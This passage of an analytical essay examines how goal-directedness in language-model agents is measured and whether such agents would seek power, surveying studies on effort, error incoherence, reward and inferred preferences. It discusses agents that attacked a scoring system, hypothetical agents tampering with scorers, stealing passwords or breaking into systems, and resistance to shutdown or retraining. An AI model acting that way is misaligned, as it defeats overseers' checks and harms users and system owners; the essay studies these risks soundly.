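A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53 on this scale, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this. The score also adds up over decisions, so a perfect mouse could score ten bits over ten such choices. That makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it gives long and short tasks different maximum scores.

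An agent's measured goal-directedness also depends on how difficult its goal is. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target region on a small grid without falling off a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region, the best possible agent's goal-directedness score fell, because success is weaker evidence of trying when many other ways of behaving would also have succeeded. The score stayed higher when they instead searched for whatever goal best fitted the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the real one did.

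Shah's problem returns if we choose the wrong thing to measure. Any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that computing a language model's score with respect to its own text would not be very insightful. We have to specify something outside the agent's actions, such as the state of a file or a bank balance. If we pick the wrong one, a strongly goal-directed agent can score close to zero.

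The measure also shows how goal-directedness can vary with time span. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices can affect a later outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. An agent working towards an outcome next week must therefore be at least as goal-directed towards the state through which it affects that outcome tomorrow. The reverse doesn't hold, so an agent can be strongly goal-directed towards outcomes an hour away and not at all towards outcomes a month away.

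### Trying and succeeding

Imagine a clumsy mouse that does its best to reach the cheese and still goes the wrong way four times in ten. Its MEG score is only 0.03 bits, though it could not be trying harder. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. (Shah is one of the colleagues.) Their formula is

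GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

If random choices would produce a 15 cm tower and the model is able to build an 18 cm one, but it builds one of 17 cm, it has achieved two thirds of its possible improvement over random choices.

It is hard to find out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how tall a tower a model with those errors would build.

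Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. A final task combined all of these with the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks.

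Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, even with so few blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results can't rule out that they were fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't take any. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but it still performed well below its ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

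The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, except among the Gemini models. So a single score may capture something fairly general about a model, though its scores still vary from task to task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, built towers as well within a larger task as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built nearly perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but did no better than the other models once they also had to plan the towers.

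These figures are from March and April 2025, so they are weak evidence of how hard current agents try. Everitt and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. The Hugging Face agents, which ran experiments for days to understand a scoring system, were more persistent than models that don't make the effort to measure a block twice.

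A model may also score low because it pursues the assigned goal only weakly, or because it pursues something else, such as giving short answers because its developers rewarded them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Their method is therefore useful for predicting how far an agent will go to complete a task, but not for determining whether it has goals of its own, which is what the supposition about power-seeking concerns.

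Behaviour alone may never show what a system's aims are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because being helpful may also serve bad aims. It therefore examines an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour, and presents this as only a first step.

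### Whether mistakes add up to a goal

We might learn more from an agent's failures than from its successes, since a system pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that fears about misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", pursuing its wrong goal consistently. He thinks humans are a "hot mess" of conflicting and changing aims, even though we are the most intelligent animals.

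Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into an experiment, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by the sum of squared bias and variance. A heater set to 20 degrees that always warms the room to 23 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it warms the room to 17 half the time and 23 the other half, its average is exactly right and its error-incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 21 and 25, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 31%.

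Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, on repairs to real software, and on questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed, so an attempt that passed them all had no error.

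On all of these, the models' errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that prompt longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by splitting the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, and the attempts at each software task into halves with more and fewer actions. The longer halves were substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. This is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to survive, though a question in a chat is a weak test for such a wish.

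The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer mistakes at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

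Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conflates two meanings of "incoherent". The paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is extremely incoherent, even though it almost always does what it is aiming at. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

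Sohl-Dickstein replied that a model like the first would be much better to have. If it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. A ratio of two kinds of error on exam questions doesn't show this, though it would be reassuring if true. The heater that alternates between 17 and 23 degrees has no stable wrong target, but we know this only because we measured the temperature rather than, say, its electricity consumption.

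An agent can pursue the same goal consistently even when its actions seem scattered. For example, an agent set on passing a test might copy an answer on one run, alter the scorer on the next, and steal a password on the third. Its methods vary greatly, but its purpose is the same each time, so by Soares's definition it wants to pass the test.

The experiments also leave the cause unclear, and *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that they don't establish the paper's conclusion. Longer reasoning might make a model incoherent, or a model that is already incoherent might reason for longer. One of Hägele and colleagues' own results favours the second explanation, because error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when they gave models a larger reasoning budget. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the variance, as statistics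 predicts, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues base their case for expecting incoherence partly on a counting argument. They point out that systems which optimise a fixed target are a tiny fraction of all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect AI to become an optimiser without considerable effort. But training involves considerable effort, and companies direct much of it at long tasks. The argument also infers what an AI will be like from the number of possibilities, and if that inference fails for dangerous goals, it fails for incoherence too.

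They acknowledge that they chose tasks on which, in their view, the training objective did not meaningfully differ from what people wanted. Where the two do differ, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a case, since most of the agents whose motives METR classified were trying to get a passing score. The incoherence measured in answers to science questions is therefore weak evidence about agents in that situation.

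### How much power a half-directed agent would seek

Even if we had a measure of goal-directedness that we trusted, an agent that was half as goal-directed would not necessarily seek half as much power. A small calculation shows why, using the earlier agent that can shut down, go to A or go to B. The agent has a favourite among these three endings. It picks its favourite with some probability, and otherwise picks between the other two with equal probability.

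| Chance of picking its favourite | MEG in bits | Avoids shutdown if shutdown is its favourite | Avoids shutdown if A or B is its favourite | Average over three equally likely favourites | Average if 95% of agents favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 0.21 | 40% | 80% | 67% | 42% |
| 90% | 1.02 | 10% | 95% | 67% | 14% |
| 100% | 1.58 | 0% | 100% | 67% | 5% |

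If an agent is equally likely to favour any of the three endings, it avoids shutdown two times out of three, however goal-directed it is. An agent with no goal does so because two of the three endings are not shutdown. Greater goal-directedness only makes an agent's behaviour depend more on what its goal is, so if training nearly always produces agents that favour shutdown, the more goal-directed ones are safer.

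The model leaves out the difficulty of getting power. A random agent can reach room A by chance, but it won't gain control of a data centre that way. Suppose that an attempt takes fifty steps and that any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds in about 61%, and at 99.9% in about 95%. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore carry an agent across what looks like a threshold for *succeeding*, rather than for trying. The unreliable agent might make just as many attempts and fail at most of them, and an agent that noticed and corrected its mistakes could succeed with much lower reliability at each step.

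An agent can also fall short of full goal-directedness by refusing to do certain things. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require this. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. In Turner's example, breaking into computers had a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan 70%. If random behaviour never succeeds, an agent that always chooses the safe plan scores 70/90, or 0.78, on Everitt and colleagues' formula. An agent that chooses the break-in 78% of the time and otherwise does nothing gets the same score, so the score alone doesn't show which agent refuses to break in.

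No theorem discussed in this debate fills the gap. Most assume an agent that always chooses the best action by its own standards. Turner and Tadepalli's result on retargetable agents covers imperfect ones, but it also covers an agent that chooses at random, so the tendency it describes doesn't have to come from pursuing a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about intermediate states comes closest, because it compares degrees of goal-directedness towards a means and an end. But it applies only if all of the agent's influence on the end passes through the means. The complete state of the world tomorrow would meet this condition, but the agent's bank balance tomorrow usually would not, because the agent's choices can affect next week in other ways. The theorem also doesn't determine which state of the world the agent will favour. For example, an agent that wants to be switched off next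 week may be highly goal-directed towards a state tomorrow in which it has given away its passwords.

A threshold could also lie in the stakes. An agent might somewhat dislike taking power but stand to gain something by it. A perfect maximiser in that position always takes power if the gain outweighs the dislike, even slightly, and only then. A less consistent agent changes over gradually, sometimes taking power for a small gain and sometimes passing up a large one. If real agents are anything like this, the less consistent ones will give some warning in low-stakes tests, but the most goal-directed ones may give none.

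## What a final goal could be in a language-model agent

We can measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal only after deciding which goal to look for. Cheese is an obvious choice for a mouse, but a language-model agent has several candidate goals, and they predict different behaviour.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for at most $900. The agent has bought a refundable $400 flight and is holding a hotel room when the user writes that the trip is cancelled. The developer has left testing software running by mistake, and it will give the agent a passing grade if the agent ends up with a flight and a room within the budget.

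| What the agent might want for its own sake | What it does when the user cancels |
|---|---|
| A high score, like those it earned in training | Books the room, because the software counts bookings |
| For this trip to happen | Books the room, and would do so without the software |
| To do what the user asks | Releases the room and refunds the flight |
| To keep the developer's standing rules | Stops, and asks before refunding the flight if a rule requires confirmation for payments |
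| To act like the conscientious assistant it learned to be | Releases the room, refunds the flight, and mentions the airport parking that the user forgot |
| Whatever ranks highest in the preferences inferred from its other choices | Carries on if it has consistently preferred trips that go ahead, and otherwise stops |

The user's instruction takes up two of these rows because it can give an agent two different goals. An agent that wants this particular trip to happen is like the coffee robot, and would treat a cancellation as an obstacle. If the agent instead wants to do what the user asks, the cancellation is the next request to carry out. This second agent has no reason to resist being stopped, but it isn't necessarily safe, since it might try to get users to ask for easier things.

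The developer's rules are an odd candidate for a final goal. A rule against overspending limits how an agent books trips, but an agent with only that rule could obey it by doing nothing. The same rule would become a goal if the agent wanted nobody *anywhere* to overspend, and the agent might then have a reason to take control of other people's bank accounts.

Character and rules will usually lead to the same behaviour, because developers train the character partly to follow the rules. The behaviour differs when no rule covers the situation, as in the parking example. A character could also include a desire for power that the model learned from stories about AI.

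Several of the candidates predict that the agent will stop when the trip is cancelled, so we could not tell from one cancellation which candidate is right. We would have to vary the circumstances, for example by switching off the testing software or having a stranger send the cancellation.

### What reward does in training

Turner argued in 2022 that a trained agent is not, in general, trying to get reward. Reward looks like the natural candidate for a final goal because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical signal. But the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the agent's parameters, so that the computations that led to it become more likely to run in similar situations, and this need not make reward the agent's goal.

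In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to the rubbish at the time, so the update strengthens something like "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up". It does not strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part. The robot may later work out what the button does and realise that it could press the button itself. But doing so would gradually train it to press the button and leave rubbish on the floor, a bad outcome for a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish.

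Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction without making it people's main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever comes with it. If the target in training is always the only red object, an agent that likes red things will score as well as one that likes reward. The Lisbon agent's training may have rewarded completed bookings, satisfied customers and tidy itineraries all at once, and we couldn't tell from its scores which of these it came to care about.

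Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks they don't apply to realistic agents, because they require far too much exploration. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. People can avoid addiction to a drug by never trying it, but if the theorems applied to them, the existence of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would be enough to make them travel there and take it.

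Turner claims that reward need not become the agent's goal, though he accepts that it can. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The Lisbon agent would be a reward optimiser if it reliably preferred a pass with no trip to a trip with no pass.

Turner has since withdrawn part of his original argument. It assumed that an agent early in training would not think about reward. But a language model has already read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have such thoughts for training to strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own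 reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Another objection is that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that runs a more sophisticated learning process internally. That process might search for reward even though the training algorithm does not, so we can't infer an agent's final goal from its training algorithm alone.

Turner also distinguishes wanting reward from finding unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are hard to classify. They went to great lengths to get a passing score, as reward optimisers would, but many of them had impossible tasks and so never had to choose between doing the task and getting the score.

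This matters for the power-seeking theorems, which use reward functions to represent goals. Turner has added a warning to one of his early posts on instrumental convergence that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception. The theorems remain true, because we can interpret the rewards as how much an agent wants each state. But they are then results about most goals, not about most of the training signals a developer might choose. To apply them to training signals, we would need to know what each signal trains an agent to want.

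Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is less affected by this problem, because its reward functions represent goals that an agent might have learned. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can also avoid it if we treat the reward as a setting of the training process and look only at what the trained agent does. We would still have to show that changing the reward redirects the agent as the theorem requires.

The confusion extends beyond machines. In slides on how reward might work in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on it. Reward should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that drive learning, but it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. It isn't obvious that anything meets both demands.

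### Goals written in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for an agent's goals in its files instead of its training. The language agents they describe combine a language model with files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. A program selects relevant sentences from the files and gives them to the model, which writes a plan. The program then carries out the plan and adds the results to the files.

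The main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading his neighbours to vote for him. On this account, we can find out what Sam wants by reading his file, and presumably change it by editing the file.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that writing an agent's goal in natural language makes misalignment much less likely. A developer who wants a red Lego brick on top of a blue one can write exactly that, instead of rewarding the height of some part of the brick. An agent whose file gives it the goal of opening chests will collect keys only when there are chests to open. The developer can also write side constraints, such as "Do not harm humans".

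They illustrate the effect with Carlsmith's estimates, which imply about a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an existential catastrophe through loss of control. They reduce two of his four probabilities to a tenth and halve another:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

This is 0.05%, and with much smaller reductions they get 1.9%. The accuracy of these results depends on the reductions, which they offer as illustrations, not measurements.

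If the Lisbon agent works like this, its file contains a sentence about booking the trip. When the user cancels, the program deletes the sentence, and no goal remains for which power would be useful. This would be about the best explanation available to someone who thinks language-model agents do not seek power.

But the underlying model might pursue goals that are not in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed goals of its own. If asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this would be difficult, because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. Its parameters also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could follow a long-term plan only by storing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

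This reply is much less convincing now that companies train models specifically to work as agents. Such a model can hardly be unaware that its output has effects. The Hugging Face agents knew that something would score their actions. Investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected, but needed another model's help to read most of them.

The attack also shows that a written goal may not control an agent, since agents acknowledged the limits of their task before breaking them. A sentence in a file works as a desire only if the model reliably acts on it, and training determines whether it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents made by reinforcement learning, but developers now use reinforcement learning on the models inside language agents. This training could teach a model to value a useful means for its own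 sake, even if the model can explain the difference between means and ends.

Goldstein has since taken a less hopeful view. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list several challenges to the idea that alignment will save us, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours and that instrumental convergence suggests they will seek power and self-preservation.

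### Preferences inferred from choices

If we can't tell what an agent wants from the reward or the file, we could offer it choices and see what it picks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each of 23 language models which of two it would prefer.

The models' answers were not always consistent, so Mazeika and colleagues treated the value of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

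P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x's average is 1 point above y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found the averages and spreads that best fitted each model's answers. These values predicted preferences more accurately for larger models.

Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. These rankings could have failed to fit the models' choices, and they fitted much less well for small models, whereas Shah's utility function for a twitching creature is constructed to fit any behaviour.

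Some of the other results look like means-end reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 small situations in which either of two starting points could lead to either of two endings, with different probabilities. Larger models tended to value a starting point according to where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models seem to have been using causal knowledge.

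These are still answers to questions about imaginary situations. A model might rank outcomes consistently because it has learned what a thoughtful person would say, without being disposed to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings were more alike, and they suspect this is because of overlapping training data. They also tested whether the rankings predicted less restricted answers, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, so the rankings do help predict other answers, but this test did not examine whether they predict actions.

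Larger models tended to give lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though a few capable models did not. Most models moderately favoured outcomes in which an AI gained power without coercion, and this preference did not change with model size. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These results do not show that a model would seize power to get what it ranks highly.

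To reveal a final goal, a ranking should also stay the same when the wording changes. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome half the time, and the method treats it as indifferent between them. The researchers also report that larger models answered more consistently when the same comparison was presented in different ways.

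A stricter test than swapping the order of two sentences would describe the same outcome in very different words. "The user gets $400 back" and "the user loses the flight to Lisbon" can describe the same cancelled booking. An agent that cares about the outcome should rank the two descriptions equally, and should act on the same ranking when it has a real booking to cancel. If its choice depends on the wording, the ranking reflects how it responds to sentences rather than anything it wants from the world.

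People's preferences can also depend on how someone asks about them. Kim discusses research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they make a decision. Kim proposes a minimal standard of instrumental rationality, on which an agent's beliefs and desires must fit together only relative to a particular goal. The Lisbon agent could meet this standard by being consistent about flights, hotels and money until the booking is finished, without having a single ranking of all possible outcomes.

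### Whether an agent would protect its goal

An agent that has a final goal may not keep it. Bostrom predicted that most agents would try to preserve their goals, and the standard argument is that an agent must judge any change of goal by the goal it has now. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It asks which choice would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

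There are exceptions. In one example from the 2021 paper, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to change its goal. Complying could lead to more paperclips than refusing, depending on how the kidnapper would respond to a refusal.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject the standard argument itself. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis makes no assumption about whether an agent's ends are reasonable, so it can rely only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can drop a goal without violating means-rationality, because in dropping it the agent does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

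A critic of the paper illustrates this with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this, but doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is not instrumentally irrational at any time.

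The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that keeping her goal is necessary for getting one. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this objection. They answer that an agent that still has a goal can't yet have failed to achieve it by abandoning it. The failure comes later, when the agent no longer has the goal. The critic responds that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means, and Marian doesn't take them on the first day, regardless of when the failure occurs.

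The dispute is about how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose an agent can either make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, or make 10 on the first day, then start caring about cakes instead and bake 10 a day for the remaining nine. If it judges the whole future by its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 100 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, both plans are worth 100.

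An agent of the second kind would be very strange. If it could start caring about grains of sand on a beach with a million grains, it would do so immediately, because it could then succeed with almost no effort. One reader made this objection in the online discussion of the paper, and others complained that the argument works only for extremely short-sighted agents. Southan denied assuming either short-sightedness or this way of counting. He said that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, and that his point was only that it doesn't frustrate anything.

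In the discussion, Southan also conceded that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it normally makes an agent more likely to achieve that goal. He claimed only that rationality doesn't *require* it, and said that his argument doesn't predict what any agent will do. One reader suggested that AI systems will protect their values for other reasons, such as that humans do and current models seem to, and Southan agreed that this was plausible. But that suggestion depends on assumptions about what the systems are like, and he noted that the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to apply even to a completely alien superintelligence.

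The critics seem right about agents that judge plans by their present goals. For such an agent, knowingly giving up the goal is usually a bad plan, whether or not anyone could call the agent irrational afterwards. Gallow's bias towards keeping one's desires also concerns such agents. But Southan, Ward and Semler are right that having a goal doesn't guarantee that an agent chooses this way.

Even the claim that Marian must be irrational at *some* particular moment is open to question. Andreou (2023) discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could make no mistake on either day and still be irrational over the two days.

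The dispute also affects part of Turner's argument about reward. His robot leaves the button alone because pressing it would eventually make the robot stop caring about rubbish. If nothing in instrumental rationality requires the robot to protect its present concerns, it could press the button without making a mistake. His main point about what reward strengthens does not depend on the dispute.

Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence about whether models prefer to keep their values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, then asked the model to compare these futures with others. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. The standard argument predicts this, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values. A model could also give such answers because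 people generally dislike the idea of someone rewriting their values.

The Lisbon agent's response to the cancellation may not show whether it protects its final goal. If that goal is to do what the user asks, the cancellation changes only its task, so stopping is compatible with protecting the goal. We would learn more by telling the agent that its developer is about to train it to ignore users.

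### What needs a lasting goal

Much of the instrumental convergence argument applies even to an agent whose goal lasts only until it finishes a task. The Lisbon agent, like the coffee robot, has a reason to stay switched on until its task is done. It may have the same reason to take a password that would help. These reasons end when the task does, unless the agent also has a goal that continues afterward.

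| Instrumental goal | With a goal that ends with the task | With a lasting final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on | Useful until the trip is booked or cancelled | Useful for as long as the goal can still be advanced |
| Gaining access or resources | Useful if they help with this booking | Also useful to store for later |
| Improving one's abilities | Useful if the improvement pays off before the deadline | Much more often worth the effort |
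| Protecting one's goal | A reason to avoid a cancellation, if the goal is for this trip to happen | Also a reason to resist retraining |

Whether seizing extra access saves an agent time depends on the length of its goal. Suppose the agent could spend two hours breaking into a travel agency's system, after which each booking would take an hour less. It would lose an hour overall if it had one trip to book, break even with two, and save 98 hours with a hundred. An agent that cares only about booking the Lisbon trip should therefore leave the system alone, even if it has no scruples about breaking in.

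The theorems often assume a lasting goal. Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable result is about agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent gives the future a lot of weight. An agent that cares about nothing after Friday's booking deadline fits neither description, though it could still do harm before Friday.

A lasting goal would not be enough on its own because, as Thorstad points out, what helps with one goal may not help with an agent's whole set of goals. Staying switched on might help the Lisbon agent complete its booking but stop it from doing what the user now asks.

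A task also has to end, whereas an agent told to make Bostrom's 32 paperclips could go on checking them indefinitely. If the user had asked the agent to "keep finding me cheaper holidays", the break-in would have been worth the effort by the third trip. The agent would have a reason to stay on and keep its access for as long as the instruction stood, even if it had no final goal of its own.
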